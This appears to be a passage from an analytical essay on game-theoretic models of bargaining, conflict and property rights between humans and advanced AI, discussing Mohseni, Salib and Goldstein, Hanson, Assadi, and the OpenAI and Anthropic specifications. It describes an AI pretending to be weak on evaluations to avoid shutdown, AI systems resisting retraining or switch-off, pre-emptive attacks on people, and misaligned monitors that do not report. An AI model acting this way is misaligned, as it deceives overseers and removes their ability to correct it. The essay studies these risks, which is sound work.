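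The danger is greater if AI systems do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors may not report anyone. Mohseni assumes that the chance of detection falls in proportion to the share of systems that are misaligned. If that chance starts at 30 per cent, misaligned systems die out when they make up less than a third of the population and take over when they make up more. He therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

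This result is much less of a problem for the small-care argument. If aligned systems give away only a trillionth of their resources, a misaligned system grows faster by about one part in a trillion and would need something like a trillion generations to outgrow them by much. Selection seriously threatens mainly the more generous care that would leave people no worse off.

Generous systems may also leave the giving to one another. If several AI systems care about people, each gets what it wants when another gives, so those that care most end up giving and grow more slowly than the rest. Mohseni proves that if even one system with some resources cares less than the minimum required of a single AI that dictates terms, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their old welfare. One well-aligned AI among several therefore can't guarantee people anything better unless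 someone can make the others contribute.

Training may also make an AI care about something that only roughly matches human welfare, such as high ratings from users. If an AI has an α of 0.9 but half of the measure it cares about is unaffected by what happens to people, it bargains like an AI that cares about people directly with an α of 0.82.

### Promises before the balance of power shifts

People might try to settle the terms while AI still needs them. Suppose today's agreement gives them a payoff of 0.8. If they let development continue, the AI will become independent and able to produce 1,000 units. It will keep about 964 of these, leaving people with a payoff of 0.3. Both sides would be better off than they are today under an agreement in which the AI produces 810 units and people get 0.85. But people know that the AI will have no reason to keep to this agreement once it is strong,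 so they halt development and both sides miss out on the gains.

A promise that the AI could not later break would solve this problem, but it would have to hold even if the AI became able to outwit whoever enforces it. People are in a better position to demand such a promise while they can still stop development, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

Enough alignment also solves the problem, but a moderate amount can make it worse. Mohseni worked through an example with many combinations of the AI's future independence and bargaining power. People halted wastefully in 65 per cent of the combinations when the AI did not care about them, 86 per cent when its alignment (α) was 0.8, 43 per cent at 0.99 and none at 0.998. Moderate alignment led to more wasteful halts because the AI treats people so well at first that they have more to lose when the balance of power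 shifts.

To halt an AI in time, people also need to know how capable it has become. Suppose they would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they could not tell whether it was aligned. If continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI and an evaluation has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a deliberately poor performance, pretending to be weak brings it 60 on average, so it will pretend if it loses less than that by doing so. An aligned AI has the same reason to pretend if it also wants to keep running. In this model, people therefore cannot infer from a hidden ability whether an AI is aligned, and a rule that halts systems for their capability alone makes the evaluations useless. The result also requires highly capable systems to be fairly uncommon, since otherwise people would not trust a poor performance.

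### Who controls the scarce input?

So far people have bargained as a single party, but the AI may need only some of them. Suppose the settler's island has two villages whose people dive equally well, and he needs divers from only one. Before he came, each village had 10 units of food a year, and a village without a contract will now be left with 4. If one village asks for 6 units, the other will offer to dive for 5, and they will undercut each other until one agrees to dive for 4. He depends completely on diving, but neither village benefits from his dependence. They could hold out for more only if they bargained together.

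Mohseni applies the same reasoning to computing. In one example, 5 per cent of people control something the AI needs, such as the supply of chips. They stay above their baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI's independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. These figures assume that everyone else has less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. If they had as much bargaining power and would lose as little, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

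An AI that perfectly obeyed its designers or users would not necessarily protect anyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. But α in Mohseni's model measures concern for people as a whole, so a system aligned in this sense could still have an α close to zero.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because people can reliably use a system for their own ends only if it does what they want. They do not think this has to be true of every technique. A system that cared about everyone affected by its actions might refuse to help its owner seize power, but its owner would have less control over it.

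### What developers ask of their systems

Both developers' specifications put great weight on keeping people in control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. The company also promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating the control or benefits of AI in a few hands and presents public feedback on the specification as one way of keeping humanity in control.

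These commitments address the risk that a few people will use AI against everyone else, but they protect people only while OpenAI or someone else can enforce them. If a system had escaped all human control, a promise about what OpenAI would allow would make no difference, except to the extent that training had given the system the same goal.

Anthropic relies more openly on the system's own values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom, and says the company generally prefers cultivating these to imposing strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how severe and reversible a potential harm would be and how vulnerable the people involved are. It lists the protection of vulnerable groups and the welfare of all sentient beings among the values for Claude to weigh. Nothing in that list makes a person's claim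 to consideration depend on being useful or able to retaliate.

Yet Anthropic gives higher priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's main reason, a worry that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. Oversight is meant to protect people if Claude's care for them is missing or misdirected.

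Some commentators think it would be safer to build systems that only follow instructions. A system with its own long-term goals, even good ones, might decide it must resist its overseers for the greater good. Mohseni's result about control gives this worry some support, because an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. But an AI that cares only about following instructions would not be guided by concern for people if nobody was left to give it good instructions, and it might serve whoever had seized control.

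If oversight failed, people would have to rely on the care that Anthropic hopes to cultivate. The constitution describes what that care should be like, but this is not evidence that training has produced it, or that it is strong enough to last once the system no longer needs anyone's approval.

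## Can law take the place of shared values?

Most people live safely among strangers who care little about them, largely because those strangers obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that law could also protect people from powerful AI systems.

Hanson compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to move to. Someone who had to emigrate would want good things to buy, people who would pay for her skills, and little theft or violence. She would not look for short, stupid, sickly citizens, or choose a country by how its citizens answer surveys about their values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks we should likewise want them to be capable partners who settle disputes by law. Later, people will be more like retirees with few skills to sell, and will mainly need the robots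 to respect their property. The robots will need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If they apply the same law to people, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on income from what they own.

One reader objected that builders who could make robots obey the law could give them other values too, such as non-violence. An AI system that obeys because its builders made it value obedience shares a value with people, though a narrower one than care for their welfare. Law takes the place of shared values only if obeying also serves the goals of a system that doesn't value obedience.

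### Why each side might attack first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that have some chance of defeating people but can't be sure of it. Such a system is its developer's property under present law. If it shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company has reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The courts and police would back the company, so a system that expects this has reason to resist.

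In the model, the AI and people can each attack the other side or leave it alone. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching an AI off or retraining it counts. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first and people's second.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

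As with Gauthier's two farmers, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and accept that other assumptions about the payoffs would give a different game.

Punishing AI systems for crimes would not help, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people can still make the system work for them but have to treat it better, so that its payoff from obeying is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The system would then obey, since fighting people who exploit it would bring only 1,000. But this arrangement is fragile. If attacking a passive opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, an exploited AI and its owners would have only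 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which adds up to more than 4,000.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who wrong them. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because there might be no court left to hear the case after a breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

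Suppose each of these exchanges is worth 3 to each side. The two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, and after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI trades | 0; 5,000 | More than 5,000; more than 5,000 |

Now neither side gains by attacking a partner who will keep trading. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so each has to trust the other. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a chance of about one in a thousand that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If it is worth 10,000, trading remains the better choice until the chance of attack passes five in six. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help even if it left the payoffs unchanged, because it would signal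 that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had similar abilities, so the findings are weak evidence about how a partner would act if it could do almost everything better by itself.

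The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the parties are patient enough, as with the settler who chooses between tribute and a raid. At 3 per exchange, even an endless series is worth more than 5,000 only if each exchange is worth more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. Parties could easily meet this condition if they traded thousands of times a day, but probably not if they traded twice a year.

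A more serious problem is that the model gives the winner of a war only a one-time gain. An AI system that seized people's mines and power stations could go on using them. If they brought it more each year than trade would, repeating the trade would never make it the better choice.

### When people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal works in the long run only while human labour is worth something to AI systems. They rely on comparative advantage but, like Noah Smith, make an exception for AI systems that are short of energy. Such systems would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

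Rights also would not restrain the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, since it would have to win while losing almost nothing, and so fast that people could not destroy the resources it wanted.

The prospect of an AI that could easily defeat people could undermine peace before such an AI exists. In the model, peace requires trade with no fixed end. If both sides knew the date by which the AI would be able to win easily, people would have reason to attack just before that date, and the AI would have reason to attack just before people did. Uncertainty about the date would weaken this reasoning. Salib and Goldstein also worry about sudden changes in power, and would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight,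 or keep their abilities private.

### How war could start when both sides prefer peace

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein looks more closely at why bargaining might fail. Suppose people and AI systems have 100 units of resources to divide, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40 units from war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

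One obstacle to agreement is private information about strength. If the AI systems think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, they expect 56 units from war. If people think they have a 60 per cent chance, they expect 48. Together the two sides want at least 104 units, but there are only 100. They could agree if they knew the true chances, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength. Proving that strength may also be dangerous, because if an AI system showed people how it could shut down their power grid, they would know what to repair.

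Goldstein sees other likely sources of such disagreement besides the difficulty of measuring AI systems' abilities. People and AI systems have never fought a war, so they have no earlier result to learn from, and they may analyse the same evidence very differently. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

The other main obstacle is that a side whose power is growing cannot make credible promises. This could lead people to halt AI development, and it could also lead to war. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. There are 100 units of resources to divide each year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of both years' resources. By fighting now, people can expect 90 per cent of the remaining 160 units, or 144, and the AI systems can expect 16. Both would do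 better under a deal that gave people 170 units over the two years and the AI systems 30.

But next year the AI systems will expect 72 units from war, so they will not leave people more than 28. Even if the AI systems hand over all 100 units this year, people will get at most 128 in total. People therefore attack now, and AI systems that foresee this may strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as a historical example of an attack meant to prevent a shift in power.

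Bargaining over power itself is even harder. An AI system that agrees to have an off switch will be weaker in every later negotiation, and so will people who agree to let the system improve itself. Goldstein suggests measuring AI systems' abilities better and capping how fast those abilities grow.

His model, too, excludes systems dramatically stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. He compares their position to that of people who step on ant-hills. A court might hold less powerful AI systems to a promise they made a year earlier, but only if someone could carry out its judgments.

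### Who would enforce the law?

People can enforce the law against AI systems only while they keep their leverage, which Mohseni expects to shrink as the systems grow more capable. Once that leverage is gone, people's rights would depend on AI systems enforcing them.

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would have a selfish reason not to seize people's property. If they did, each would have to worry that its own might be seized next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's does not depend on AI systems wanting human labour. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepted a scenario in which AI systems do basically all the work while people live on the proceeds of their land and companies.

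Assadi asks why the other American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned peasants' crops, and economic activity collapsed.

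Suppose an AI system owns 100 units of property and would get 1 more as its share if it joined others in robbing people. It should refuse to take part if doing so would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. If it owned 1,000 units, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. So the fear of losing their own property gives AI systems a stronger reason for restraint as they become richer than people, provided that robbing people would put that property at risk.

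Law might not take the place of shared values, because AI systems could agree that only AI systems can own property. Before 1865, courts in the American South protected land and contracts among white people, and also protected white owners' property in black slaves. Slavery lasted for generations without making white owners fear that they would be enslaved next. The line between people and AI systems could be just as clear, since no AI system will ever turn into a human being. A rule that let the other 49 US states rob Alaska would be different, because people in each of those states would have reason to fear that theirs could be next.

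Assadi discusses this possibility, and doubts that "AIs vs. humans" would be the natural division if many kinds of AI system had developed within mixed organisations. He notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but doesn't rob him. This example is weak because the police protect the ice-cream seller, and it doesn't show who would fill that role between AIs and humans.

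Assadi also argues that robbing the weak has often hurt the robbers. The United States government had made treaties with the Cherokee, but under President Andrew Jackson it took their land and sent them west. Other tribes then found it hard to take the government's offers seriously, which made the wars against them worse. But that harm to the government came from other possible victims who could still fight. White landowners had little reason to fear for their own titles, and Georgia gave much of the Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. Assadi accepts that the British colonists of Tasmania may have gained by taking everything, because the Tasmanians were so much weaker and had no authorities to negotiate with.

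Assadi's argument would be stronger if AI systems concluded from the seizure of human property that anyone obsolete can lose what they own. Every system would then have reason to worry, because newer models will eventually surpass it. The systems would have much less reason to worry if they concluded only that humans can lose what they own. Bringing AI systems into human property law early, as Assadi recommends, might make the broader conclusion more natural, but it would not stop them from agreeing on the narrower one.

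AI systems may also never form a society that needs law. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that one system could gain control of the world, or that several could build a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals. It treats the question as a hard one and does not claim that a single system will necessarily emerge. Assadi agrees that a system with no rivals would have no selfish reason to respect property. But he thinks one system is unlikely to quickly leave all the others behind, and puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

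### What the law would have to say

Even if AI systems obeyed the law, people might not live well under it. Hanson's retirees need savings, and many people own almost nothing. Those with property could still fall behind. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, people would have more than four times their original wealth, but less than 4 per cent of the total. They could be comfortable if food and housing were cheap, but not if AI systems had bid up the price of land. People with money to invest might keep up by investing in the most productive AI companies.

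Whoever controls the legislature can also change the law. Hanson allows that citizens of a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants voting to overturn the law that the citizens prosper under. Salib and Goldstein point out that a human government could tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became worthless. AI systems in control of a government could do the same to people. If they wanted the islanders' gardens, they could pass a law forcing the islanders to sell the land at a price the AI systems set.
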